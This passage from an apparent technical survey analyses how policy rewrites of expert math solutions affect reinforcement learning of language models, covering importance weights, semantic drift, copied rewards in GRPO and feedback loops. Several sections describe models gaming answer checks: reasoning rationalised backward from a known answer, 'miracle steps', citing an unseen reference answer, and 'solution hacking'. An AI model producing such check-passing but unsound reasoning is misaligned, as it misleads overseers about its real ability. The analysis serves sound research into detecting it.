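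Zhao and colleagues' denominator of 1 barely changes a rewritten token's weight when the guided policy was confident in that token. If the guided policy gave the token a probability of 0.9 and the policy being trained gives it 0.3, the weight is 0.30 instead of 0.33. The error is larger for the policy's own unguided solutions, which make up 60 percent of their training set for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At the start of training, these tokens should have a weight of 1, but a token that the policy chose with probability 0.3 gets a weight of 0.3. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as low-variance and unbiased. "Low-variance" is fair because the weights never exceed 1, but an unbiased method would need the real denominator.

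The table gives the weight of a single token at the first update under each treatment.

| Treatment | Example | Rewrite token, 0.9 guided and 0.3 unguided | Rewrite token, 0.9 guided and 0.01 unguided | Token from an unguided attempt, probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratio | Wang and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guided denominator | Zhang and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.011 | 1 |
| Denominator of 1 | Zhao and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

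### Measuring the remaining gap

Zhang and colleagues measured the perplexity of four kinds of text on 300 problems at several points during training. Expert solutions always had the highest perplexity and the policy's unguided attempts the lowest. Rewrites fell in between, much closer to the unguided attempts, as did solutions the policy wrote after seeing only the final answer. This is good evidence that rewriting makes solutions more probable on average, because the comparison uses the same problems throughout and perplexity doesn't automatically increase with length.

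But an average can hide the tokens that matter most. Suppose a 300-token rewrite has 290 tokens with an unguided probability of 0.9 and ten, where the expert's ideas come in, with a probability of 0.01. Its perplexity is 1.29, lower than the 1.34 that Wu and colleagues measured for Llama 3's own correct solutions to MATH problems. Yet the policy would produce those ten tokens unaided only once in 10²⁰ tries.

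Zhao and colleagues report less encouraging figures for the average log-probability of the expert solutions and of the texts that replaced them. A value closer to zero means a more probable text. Only the second row for each model concerns rewrites.

| Model and problems | Number of problems | Expert solution | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, self-solved | 28,752 | −184.44 | −83.36 |
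| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewritten | 11,620 | −280.64 | −259.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, self-solved | 26,947 | −193.01 | −127.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewritten | 16,335 | −341.57 | −303.44 |

For Qwen, replacing the expert solution with the policy's own work raised the log-probability 55 percent of the way to zero, while rewriting the expert solution raised it less than 8 percent of the way. For Llama, the shares were 34 and 11 percent. On the problems where neither approach produced a correct solution, the expert solutions were even less probable, with log-probabilities of −296.03 for Qwen and −388.17 for Llama.

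These numbers must be totals for whole responses, since an average of −184 per token would be implausibly low. Totals depend on response length, which Zhao and colleagues don't give alongside them. If the expert solutions for Qwen's rewritten problems averaged 300 tokens, their total of −280.64 would correspond to a perplexity of about 2.5. If the rewrites averaged 400 tokens, their total of −259.44 would correspond to a perplexity of about 1.9, a clear improvement. If they averaged 250 tokens, their perplexity would be about 2.8, worse than that of the expert solutions. Models often spell out steps that experts skip, so the totals may well understate the improvement per token.

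Length also complicates the comparison between rows. The self-solved problems are easier, and easier problems tend to have shorter solutions, whose totals would be closer to zero no matter who wrote them. The totals for Qwen and Llama can't be compared directly either, because the two models tokenize text differently. Zhao and colleagues do compare them, and suggest that Llama's instruction tuning leaves less room for closing the gap, although rewriting moved Llama's total by 38 and Qwen's by only 21.

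The two sets of measurements may not conflict. They are normalised differently, and Zhao and colleagues rewrote solutions only for problems on which ten attempts had failed. Correct solutions to those problems are more likely to need steps the policy wouldn't have produced. A follow-up could report the guided and unguided probability of each token in a rewrite, to show whether the remaining gap is spread evenly through the text or concentrated in a few decisive steps.

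A lower perplexity doesn't guarantee better training data. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) chose among existing styles of response instead of rewriting them, and found that style can distort the measure. Step-by-step or repetitive text often has a low perplexity without being better to learn from. Perplexity can also wrongly favor direct answers. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, direct answers from Claude had a lower perplexity than step-by-step ones (1.96 against 2.09), but training on them gave lower accuracy (59.2 percent against 62.7). Zhang and colleagues noticed that solutions written from the answer alone sometimes had low perplexity but faulty reasoning.

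Wang and colleagues make the unguided probability an explicit goal. They train the rewriting model with GRPO and reward rewrites that the original model finds probable from the problem alone. For each rewrite of n tokens, they compute

ℓ(ŷ) = −(1/n) · Σ log π₀(ŷ_t | x, ŷ_<t)

where π₀ is the original, frozen model. They then compare this score with those of the other valid rewrites of the same problem. A rewrite one standard deviation more probable than the group's average earns 0.73 on this part of the reward, and one that is a standard deviation less probable earns 0.27. A rewrite earns nothing unless it first passes both an answer check and a step check, so the rewriting model can't profit from probable nonsense that fails them.

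In an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a rewriting model was trained without the part of the reward that favors rewrites more probable under the unguided distribution. Almost the same share of its rewrites passed the checks, 74.6 percent against 75.0 with the full reward. But after fine-tuning on the resulting data, the model averaged 39.4 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 43.2 percent when the rewriter had the full reward and 45.2 percent before any fine-tuning. On this one small model, making valid rewrites more probable under the unguided distribution prevented a good part of the forgetting.

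## How rewriting changes the meaning of reasoning steps

A rewrite can be highly probable under the policy and still be bad training data, because semantic drift may have changed the argument. (The term has an older use in research on communicating agents. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, use it for agents that come to use messages in ways that don't match their ordinary meaning.)

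Harmless rewording changes only the presentation. A model can rename a variable throughout, swap the order of two independent calculations or work out a number the expert left implicit, and every claim still follows from earlier ones. Leaving out the doubts and false starts of an unaided attempt isn't semantic drift either, though it may affect training in other ways.

A rewrite that solves the problem by a different valid method has drifted, because it no longer follows the expert's argument, but it contains no error and should receive full reward. Drift harms training when it leaves a step false or unsupported.

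### Kinds of harmful drift

The table gives a short example of each common error.

| Error | Expert's step | Rewritten step |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Since x > 0, dividing x² = 3x by x gives x = 3. | Dividing x² = 3x by x gives x = 3. |
| Changed sign | −2x < 6, so x > −3. | −2x < 6, so x < −3. |
| Changed quantifier | Some multiples of 4 are multiples of 6. | All multiples of 4 are multiples of 6. |
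| Confused variable | Ann is twice as old as Bob, so a = 2b. | Ann is twice as old as Bob, so b = 2a. |
| Skipped step | n² + n = n(n + 1), and one of two consecutive integers is even, so n² + n is even. | n² + n is always even. |
| Arithmetic slip | 17 × 6 = 102 | 17 × 6 = 112 |
| Conclusion written to fit the known answer | 6 × 7 = 42, so the answer is 42. | 6 × 8 = 48, so the answer is 42. |

An answer check has a fair chance of catching a changed sign, a confused variable or an arithmetic slip, because these usually change the final number. It will usually miss a dropped condition or a skipped step. In the first row, x = 3 is still the right answer, but a policy that learns to divide by x without checking that x isn't zero will lose solutions on other problems. The error in the last row always passes, because the model copies the answer from its prompt.

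Skipped steps are the hardest to judge. Experts often skip steps, and a policy that can already prove that n² + n is even may lose nothing by stating it without proof. The auditing prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) counts any skipped intermediate step as a flaw, along with guessing, logical errors and misused theorems. A more lenient judge would find fewer flaws in the same rewrites.

### A broken step behind a correct answer

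Consider this problem: the equation x² − 4x + 2 = 0 has roots r and s; find r² + s². The expert solution is:

> The sum of the roots is 4 and their product is 2. Since (r + s)² = r² + 2rs + s², we have r² + s² = 16 − 2 · 2 = 12.

A policy might restate it like this:

> The two roots add up to 4 and multiply to 2. To get the sum of their squares, I square the sum, which is 16, and take away the square of the product, which is 4. That leaves 12.

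The first sentence is faithful. The second replaces twice the product with the square of the product. Both equal 4 when the product is 2, so the subtraction still gives the right answer. For x² − 4x + 3 = 0, whose roots are 1 and 3, the correct answer is 10, but the rewrite's rule gives 16 − 9 = 7.

An answer check gives this rewrite full reward. A program that compared the numbers in the two texts would also flag little, since 4, 2, 16 and 12 appear in both. Catching the false rule that the policy is about to learn requires checking the second sentence.

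### How errors accumulate

Even a small risk at each step adds up. If every step of a ten-step solution has a 5 percent chance of breaking in the rewrite, and the steps break independently, the chance that all ten survive is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If rewriting has a 5 percent chance of changing the meaning of each step, independently of the others, a twenty-step solution has a 0.36 probability of staying intact. To keep 95 percent of ten-step solutions intact, the risk per step would have to be about half a percent. This fits the report by Liu and colleagues that drift was worst in multistep problems.

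Real errors are probably not independent. A model that misreads the problem may get several steps wrong in one rewrite and none wrong in others. With a 5 percent risk of error at each of ten steps, the share of intact solutions can range from 50 percent, if no rewrite contains more than one error, to 95 percent, if all the errors fall in the same 5 percent of rewrites. Assuming independent errors gives 60 percent, which is near the low end of that range.

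Having the expert solution in the prompt also lets the model reach the correct answer after making an error. In an unaided attempt, a wrong intermediate value tends to lead to a wrong answer, which the answer check catches. A guided model can make the same mistake, then use the expert's correct value on the next line or copy the final answer.

A model whose rewrites pass the final-answer check much more often can still produce much worse training data. Suppose that 60 of 100 rewrites are intact and 40 contain a broken step. If 90 percent of the broken ones end on a wrong answer, the check lets through 64 rewrites, of which 4 (6 percent) are broken. If 90 percent of them end on the right answer because the model copied it, the check lets through 96, of which 36 (38 percent) are broken.

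### Reasoning written from the answer alone

The risk is easiest to see when a model is given the final answer without the expert's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested this as a variant of their method and published a failed example. It uses the earlier problem of maximising (x + 2y + 3)/√(x² + y² + 1), whose answer is √14. The prompt contained the problem, an instruction to think step by step, and an output format that apparently had the answer already filled in.

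After giving up on Lagrange multipliers, the model asserted that any function of the form

(ax + by + c)/√(x² + y² + d)

has a maximum of √(a² + b² + c²). Putting in 1, 2 and 3 gives √14. But the rule is false, because it ignores d. For positive c and d the maximum is √(a² + b² + c²/d), which agrees with the model's rule here only because d happens to be 1. With d = 4 the true maximum would be about 2.69, while the model's rule would still give 3.74.

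The rewrite guided by the full expert solution was sound and differed harmlessly from that solution. The expert first argued that x and y could be assumed positive, whereas the rewrite took the absolute value of x + 2y + 3, which made that assumption unnecessary.

Zhang and colleagues compare the flawed derivation to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. They chose this example to illustrate the problem and don't report how often the problem occurred. The example therefore shows that answer-only guidance can produce this failure, but it doesn't show that full solutions prevent it.

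*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of reasoning as rationalization, a coherent story that leads to a known conclusion and passes filters on the outcome. The paper also found that models trained on such reasoning more often stated their answer early on new problems, even though nobody had shown them the answers.

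Knowing the answer doesn't always make reasoning worse. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the correct answers and tested whether this changed the quality of their reasoning. In one test, the models looked for faulty steps in existing solutions, and 11 of 12 comparisons showed no significant difference. In a second test, the models wrote their own reasoning, which the researchers scored for faithfulness, informativeness and grammar. The scores barely changed on grade-school mathematics and rose slightly on a set of reading questions.

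These results are only weak reassurance about rewriting. The models could probably solve most of the grade-school problems anyway, so they had little need to invent a justification. In rewriting, the policy often gets the expert's help because it has failed to solve the problem. The scores in the second test might also miss a fluent derivation built on a false formula, like the one Zhang and colleagues found.

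### How many rewrites pass a check

Wang and colleagues put rewrites through an answer check and a step check, in which another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged whether the reasoning was consistent and logically sound. The table gives the percentage that passed both.

| Rewriting method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, method of Yang and colleagues | 53.4 | 66.3 | 69.3 |
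| Fixed prompt, method of Zhao and colleagues | 53.5 | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Rewriter trained with reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 75.0 | 77.4 |

The larger models did better, and training the rewriter added seven to eight points over the better of the two fixed prompts. Even so, between a fifth and two-fifths of the trained rewriter's attempts failed. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the 3-billion-parameter rewriter solely for passing the check, its pass rate rose only to 78.3 percent. The same model also failed often outside mathematics. With fixed prompts, it passed on 57 to 59 percent of logic problems and 62 to 64 percent of medical exam questions.

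Some of these failures have causes other than drift. A rewrite also fails if the model runs out of space before finishing, gives the answer in a form the program can't match, or ignores the expert solution and makes its own mistake. The judge may also reject a valid argument. Wang and colleagues don't separate wrong answers from rejected reasoning, so we can't tell from their figures how many rewrites reached the right answer through a bad step, the number that matters most for an answer check.

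The judge may also pass unsound reasoning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently compared its verdicts with human ones, and that its errors could affect both the rewriter's training and the finished dataset.

Zhao and colleagues checked only the answers, but their problems were harder, because they showed each model the expert solution only after the model had failed a problem ten times without help.

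| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 48,006 | 48,001 |
| Solved unaided | 28,752 | 26,947 |
| Failed unaided | 19,254 | 21,054 |
| Correct answer after seeing the expert solution | 11,620 (60%) | 16,335 (78%) |
| Still no correct answer | 7,634 (40%) | 4,719 (22%) |

The percentages are shares of the problems that the model had failed unaided. A problem counts as solved if any of the ten guided tries gave the right answer, so the percentages overstate how reliable a single rewrite is. If Qwen had the same chance on every problem, a success rate of 9 percent per try would be enough to reach 60 percent in ten tries. For Llama, the rate per try would be 14 percent. Problems differ in difficulty, so the true averages are probably higher, but how much higher can't be determined from the published counts.

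Zhao and colleagues suggest that Qwen could fail ten times even when given a complete solution because it is worse at following instructions, having had no explicit instruction tuning. Their prompt may also have contributed, because it instructed the model to use the teacher's solution only if it got stuck. A model that is confident in a wrong approach could follow this instruction and never use the solution. The attempt would fail, but it would not involve drift from the expert's argument, because the model never restated that argument.

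The two sets of figures can't be compared directly because Wang and colleagues sampled one rewrite per problem and checked its reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues sampled ten and checked only the answers. Zhao and colleagues also guided the models only on problems the models had failed.

### Invalid steps behind correct answers

Several groups have measured how often models reach correct answers through bad reasoning. The models had no expert solution in the prompt, so the rates don't carry over to rewrites, but the studies do show which errors an answer check misses.

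In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by reinforcement learning with an answer check. Four annotators reviewed flawed solutions to competition problems and sorted the flaws into six categories.

| Flaw | Count |
|---|---|
| Applying an operation without checking that it is allowed | 34 |
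| Unsound method that gives the right number by coincidence | 22 |
| General rule inferred from a few cases | 21 |
| "Miracle step": the right expression appears without a derivation | 21 |
| Unproven assumption that happens to hold | 18 |
| Error that doesn't affect the final answer | 15 |

The most common flaw is a dropped condition, as in the earlier example of dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero. The rewrite that subtracted the square of the product would count as a coincidence, a category Mang and colleagues illustrate with someone who cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4.

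Miracle steps are the flaw most relevant to rewriting. Mang and colleagues asked the model for final answers with no reasoning and checked its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 83 percent of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63 percent of the problems whose solutions had other flaws. They suspect that the model had memorised many answers and jumped to them when a derivation failed. A policy rewriting a solution already has the answer in its prompt, so it can always make such a jump.

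Stronger models also made such errors, but less often. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which all of the small model's correct answers had relied on flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates should be lower on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose questions that had exposed this problem in the small model.

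*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures for newer models on difficult science and mathematics questions. Depending on the model, between 8.2 and 44.1 percent of the answers counted as correct came from "solution hacking", the paper's term for guessing, searching for or recalling an answer instead of working through the derivation the problem was meant to test. The rate rose with difficulty, from 2.2 percent on common problems to 28.3 percent on olympiad problems and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. If rewrites follow the same pattern, they will be least trustworthy on hard problems, where they are most needed for training.

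However, solution hacking also includes some valid reasoning. In one published case, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the sixth root, searched nearby, and found six primes that multiplied to the right number. Ren, Zhai and colleagues count this as a hack because the search replaced the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the final multiplication proves that the answer is correct. Training on this solution would therefore teach a valid, though crude, method.

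Specialists with doctorates also labelled 300 solutions by hand and judged 35.2 percent to be hacks. This figure doesn't estimate the overall rate, because the researchers deliberately included many solutions that an automatic auditor had flagged. The labels are more useful for testing automatic judges. The detector the researchers chose found only 61 percent of the hacks the specialists had confirmed, and 76 percent of those in mathematics.

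DeepSeek-V3.2 had a different task in the rewriting experiments, so its error rate there could be higher or lower. If, for example, 20 of 100 rewrites with correct answers contained an invalid step, and a judge caught 76 percent of these without rejecting any sound ones, it would remove about 15 rewrites and accept 85, of which 5 (6 percent) would still be flawed. A step check like this would be much better than an answer check, but some bad reasoning would still receive full reward.

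### Do models preserve meaning when they paraphrase?

Research on translating mathematics into formal languages tests drift more directly, because it needs paraphrases that keep the original meaning. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah (2025) had two models rephrase theorem statements and compared the results with the originals using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The similarity scores were roughly 62 to 78 percent, and Moore and Shah concluded that the paraphrases largely preserved the meaning. But such a score is poor evidence that individual steps kept their meaning. "Twice the product" and "the square of the product" are similar phrases with different meanings, and swapping one for the other would probably have little effect on the score of a whole solution.

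In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) checked more carefully whether paraphrasing changes the content of a proof. They had two strong models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, each paraphrase 744 theorems with their proofs or worked solutions in two styles. Of the 2,976 paraphrases, 96.4 percent kept every number and symbol, and the rest differed only in formatting. They also read 100 pairs by hand and found the same claims and reasoning steps in all of them. If the pairs were chosen at random, the true error rate is probably below about 3 percent.

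Capable models can therefore restate mathematics faithfully, but the prompt told them not to add, remove, merge or reorder steps, not to correct mistakes, and to stay within 30 percent of the original length. Rewriting for training usually requires nearly the opposite, since the policy has to explain the solution in its own way without copying. A strict paraphrase would probably drift less, but it would also keep the terse style and missing steps that made the expert solution improbable under the policy. The policies in rewriting experiments are also far smaller than a 397-billion-parameter model.

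The main experiment by Gui and colleagues shows how models can depart from the text they are given. They changed a single number or symbol in a proof, often making it wrong, and asked seven models to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Five of the models followed a changed number in fewer than 6 percent of their outputs. When the number could be found in the translation, they had nearly always restored the original. Two systems built for translating proofs did better but still undid more than half of the changes. When an altered proof called for rewriting 4 as 5², one of these systems wrote 2².

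Here the models' own predictions were correct, so following them instead of the text repaired the proof. The prompt also asked for Lean code that would compile, which encourages repairs. A policy that rewrites an expert solution might likewise replace a correct but unfamiliar step with the one it predicted. This would be riskiest on the problems it had failed to solve unaided, because its predictions there had already led to wrong answers.

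## What happens when a rewrite inherits the expert's reward

Suppose each rewrite of an expert solution is correct with probability p. If a trainer scores the rewrites themselves, giving 1 to correct ones and 0 to wrong ones, their average reward is p. A copied reward is always 1, so on average it is too high by

E[1 − r(ŷ)] = 1 − p

If 60 percent of the rewrites are correct, the inherited reward of 1 is too high by 0.4 on average. All of this error comes from the incorrect rewrites, which should get 0.

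The value of p depends on what counts as correct. In the earlier example where the model often copied the answer from its prompt, 96 of 100 rewrites ended on the right answer but only 60 had intact reasoning. The inherited rewards are therefore too high by 0.04 on average if correct means reaching the right answer, and by 0.4 if it means having intact reasoning. The resulting damage depends on how the learning rule turns rewards into updates.

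### Raw rewards without a baseline

Some learning rules multiply the gradient of log π(ŷ | x) by the reward itself and subtract no baseline. The rewriting term in SuperRL's formula works this way, so with copied rewards it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on every rewrite. Compared with correct rewards, copied rewards add this term to the average update:

E[(1 − r(ŷ)) · ∇ log π(ŷ | x)] = (1 − p) · E[∇ log π(ŷ | x) given that ŷ is wrong]

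The extra term pushes the policy to imitate wrong rewrites, in proportion to how common they are.

Giving every unguided attempt a reward of 1 would add noise but wouldn't push the policy in any particular direction. The gradient of log π(y | x), averaged over responses sampled from π(y | x), is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. Rewrites are sampled from the guided distribution instead, so the average is generally not zero, and a constant reward pulls the unguided distribution toward the guided one.

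If the policy learned to reproduce the guided distribution perfectly, its unguided success rate would become p. If it rewrites correctly 60 percent of the time, its success rate would rise to 60 percent on a problem it now solves 10 percent of the time, even though it has also learned the errors. On a problem it already solves 80 percent of the time, its success rate would fall to 60 percent. Copied rewards can therefore raise accuracy on hard problems but still fall well short of what training on only the correct rewrites could achieve.

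*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows such a limit in a simulation. The method shows the policy part or all of a reference solution and trains on the resulting response only if it earns a higher reward than every unguided attempt at the same problem. In the simulation, each hard problem required four difficult decisions, and the reference was wrong about three of the eight kinds of difficult decision. The policy reached 99.5 percent accuracy on new hard problems, while GRPO without guidance stayed at zero. Without the reward requirement, the policy also trained on wrong guided responses, and its accuracy was about 12.8 percent, the same as when it trained directly on the faulty reference.

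That figure is close to what imitation predicts. If the four decisions are independent, (5/8)⁴, or 15 percent, of problems avoid all three faulty kinds. The policy seems to have learned both what the reference got right and what it got wrong. With the requirement in place, an average of only 7.4 guided responses per run qualified for training. These were enough because the same decisions recurred across problems, which may happen less in real mathematics problems. The errors came from the reference rather than from rewriting, but an update that rewards everything reinforces errors from either source.

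### A trained critic

Proximal Policy Optimization subtracts a critic's prediction from the reward. The critic learns by minimising its squared error, so its best prediction for a problem is the average reward in its training data. If a share f of the responses are rewrites and the policy's unguided success rate is u, copied rewards lead the critic to predict

V = (1 − f) · u + f

With correct rewards, the last term would be f · p.

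The baseline limits the imitation. If every response to a problem were a rewrite with a copied reward of 1, the critic would learn to predict 1, every advantage would be 0, and the policy would stop changing. But when rewrites are mixed with unguided attempts, each rewrite keeps a positive advantage of about 1 − V, whether it is right or wrong.

A critic also predicts the reward partway through a response. In the rewrite that cuts the $80 jacket to $60 and then adds 10 percent of the original price, a copied reward trains the critic to predict success after that last step. If the policy later makes the same mistake unaided, the critic's prediction may stay high or even rise just after it. Implementations that compute a token's advantage partly from changes in these predictions could then reward the mistake and penalise later tokens, where the prediction falls.

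A critic uses the same network for every problem, so its inflated predictions can also spread to similar problems and outlast the rewrites that caused them. GRPO instead computes a new average reward for each group.

### A group of eight in GRPO

Suppose a group contains seven failed attempts and one wrong rewrite that inherits the expert's reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The rewrite's advantage is 0.875/0.331, about +2.65, and each failed attempt gets −0.125/0.331, about −0.38. If the trainer rescores the rewrite, all eight rewards are 0 and the group produces no update.

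The table compares this with a group in which one of the seven unguided attempts succeeded.

| Unguided attempts | Reward for the wrong rewrite | Advantage of the rewrite | Advantage of the real success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven failures | Copied (1) | +2.65 | none in group | −0.38 |
| Seven failures | Rescored (0) | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| Six failures, one success | Copied (1) | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
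| Six failures, one success | Rescored (0) | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

With a copied reward, training reinforces the wrong rewrite as strongly as the real success, whose own advantage falls by about a third.

*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of distortion by adding up the errors in a group's advantages. The sum is about 5.3 for the group with seven failures and 4.2 for the group with one real success. For a group with four rewarded responses, one of them rewarded wrongly, the formula gives 3.5 (the paper prints 3.32). A single wrong reward therefore distorts the advantages most on problems where every other attempt failed, which is where designers most want to add rewrites.

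Discounting the copied reward doesn't help in a group of failures if GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A trainer who knew that 60 percent of rewrites were correct might give each one a reward of 0.6, which would be right on average. In a group where the other seven rewards are zero, the mean would then be 0.075 and the standard deviation 0.198, so the advantage would be 0.525/0.198, or 2.65, the same as with a reward of 1. Any positive reward gives this result, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion. In versions of GRPO that skip the division, the discount would lower the advantage from 0.875 to 0.525.

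Shen and colleagues instead shrink all the advantages in a group according to an assumed rate of wrong rewards. For a group with one success in eight, their formula multiplies the advantages by 0.42 if that rate is 10 percent and by zero if it is 15 percent. Multiplying by zero would protect the policy from a lone wrong rewrite but would also discard a lone correct one, leaving little reason to add rewrites. The formula also assumes that any of the eight rewards could be wrong, whereas with a copied reward the trainer knows which one is doubtful and can check it.

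*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different fix, aimed at lucky guesses. Clipping limits the importance ratio but not the advantage, so a lone guess that happens to be right gets the full weight. The paper's replacement formula gives every rewarded response the same positive advantage, however rare success is in its group. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the average score on four benchmarks with few possible answers rose from 38.5 percent under GRPO to 43.1 percent, while the average on four open-answer benchmarks barely changed.

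The pattern fits their explanation, but it is indirect evidence. The model trained on the same mathematics problems in both cases, and the benchmarks with few possible answers were used only as tests. If a wrong rewrite had a copied reward, the new formula would weaken the push in the wrong direction but not reverse it.

### Two sources of inflated value

Correct scoring removes only part of the inflation in a group's average. Suppose the policy solves a problem 10 percent of the time unaided, 60 percent of its rewrites are correct, and each group contains seven unguided attempts and one rewrite. The expected averages are

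copied reward: (7 × 0.10 + 1) / 8 ≈ 0.21

correct reward: (7 × 0.10 + 0.60) / 8 ≈ 0.16

while the policy's own success rate is 0.10. Copying the reward adds 0.05. The other 0.06 comes from the policy's access to the expert solution while writing the rewrite, which makes it succeed more often than it could alone.

If rewrites make up a share f of the group, the two parts are f(1 − p) and f(p − u), and they sum to f(1 − u). The total doesn't depend on p, so more accurate rewriting doesn't change the inflation of the average when rewards are copied, though it increases the inflation when rewards are correct. Xia and colleagues re-evaluate the reward of each rewrite and replace the group's worst attempt with the rewrite. This also removes a failure, so in the example above the average would be about 0.175 if every group received a rewrite.

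A trainer could avoid both kinds of inflation by computing the baseline from the unguided attempts alone, but the inflation probably matters less than it sounds. Raising the baseline lowers the advantage of every unguided attempt by the same amount. Because those attempts are sampled from the policy itself, this makes individual updates noisier but doesn't change the average update. (This is exact only if the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation.) The positive advantage that a wrong rewrite receives is a more serious problem, because it pushes the policy in a consistent direction.

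GRPO's average rewards are too high on hard problems even without rewriting. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checks, cites an analysis showing that GRPO underestimates advantages on hard problems and overestimates them on easy ones. One reason is that groups with no success produce no update. At a success rate of 10 percent, groups of eight with at least one success have an average reward of 0.18, nearly as high as the 0.21 with copied rewards.

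### How errors feed into later rewrites

Training on faulty rewrites may lead the policy to write more of them. This loop probably causes the "confirmation bias" that Liu and colleagues describe.

A simple model shows when this loop would grow. Let e be the share of rewrites that contain a particular error. Suppose that after training on them, the policy makes the error at the same rate unaided, and that its next rewrites contain the error at the rate

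e_next = a + s · e

Here a is the rate at which rewriting introduces the error regardless of the policy's tendencies, and s measures how strongly those tendencies carry over when the prompt contains the expert solution.

If s is less than 1, the error rate settles at a/(1 − s), which is 0 when a is 0. With a = 0.1 and s = 0.5, an initial rate of 40 percent falls to 30, then 25, and eventually 20 percent. With a = 0 and s = 1.2, the rate rises from 40 percent to 48, 58 and 69 percent, until nearly every rewrite contains the error.

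There are reasons to expect a small s. The expert solution stays the same in every round and should keep pulling rewrites back toward the correct argument. Answer checks on the unguided attempts also discourage errors that change the final answer. But s could be larger if repeated updates on a few rewrites make an error more common in the policy than it was in the data, or if the policy mostly ignores the expert solution and carries its own mistakes into the rewrites.

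Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for a similar loop in ordinary GRPO, where an unreliable check scores the policy's own attempts. If b is the probability of a wrong response, it changes over time as

db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. J is the probability that the check rewards a correct response minus the probability that it rewards a wrong one. If J is positive, wrong responses die out, though an unreliable check slows this down. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, wrong responses take over.

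J can turn negative when the reward comes from a majority vote. In an example from *TRUER* (2026), a paper on correcting such rewards, 18 of 32 responses share one wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 give other wrong answers. The 18 responses are rewarded and the correct ones are not, so J is 0 − 18/22, or −0.82. GRPO gives the responses with the common wrong answer an advantage of +0.88 and the correct responses −1.13. Repeating such updates would make the model less likely to produce the correct answer.

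Copied rewards can't make J negative, because correct responses still earn 1. In the example with a 10 percent unguided success rate and 60 percent correct rewrites, about 6 percent of the wrong responses in the groups receive a reward, so J is 0.94. If the equation applied, wrong responses would gradually disappear.

However, the equation assumes that every wrong response is equally likely to be rewarded, whereas copied rewards always go to the errors that rewriting produces. An error found only in rewrites gets a reward of 1 every time, just like a correct solution. The equation also describes learning from the policy's own samples, where a constant reward has no systematic effect, but a constant reward on rewrites trains the policy to imitate them. Finally, the factor (1 − b)² is zero when the policy never succeeds on its own. On those problems, checking the unguided attempts does nothing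 to counter the errors in the rewrites.

Measurements of ordinary reinforcement learning suggest that undeserved rewards tend to persist but not grow. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied wrong solutions that passed an automatic check without deliberate corruption. Their share declined in one of the three families it tested and stayed flat in the other two. In one run, however, close to half of the undeserved reward went to real bugs concentrated in certain tasks, which the average hid. *Checking the Checkers* argues from theory that GRPO amplifies whatever the check accepts, including false positives, but the measurements above don't show such growth. They also don't involve rewrites, so they can't rule out a loop driven by copied rewards.

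### What an answer check leaves in place

Even after rescoring with an answer check, a rewrite that reaches the right answer through invalid steps gets an advantage of +2.65 in a group of failures. Every token in the rewrite receives that advantage, so in the earlier example about the roots of a quadratic, the false rule gets the same advantage as the correct sum of the roots.

*HEAL* (2026) gives an extreme example of what a model may write when its prompt contains the answer: "Since the reference answer is 36, the Final Answer is 36". This passes an answer check, but when the policy trains on it with the answer removed from the prompt, it learns to cite a reference it can't see. HEAL looks for such shortcuts by comparing how improbable each step is with how confident the model becomes in the answer after that step, then discards the most suspicious 20 percent of solutions.

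Solutions with smaller errors can also get full marks. As an example of their method working well, Phan and colleagues print a guided solution to a problem about cutting the corners off a rectangular prism. It states that the prism's six faces form two pairs of identical faces, when there are three pairs. The solution got full marks because the mistake doesn't affect the count of 36 edges. The method would therefore train the policy on the false statement along with the rest.

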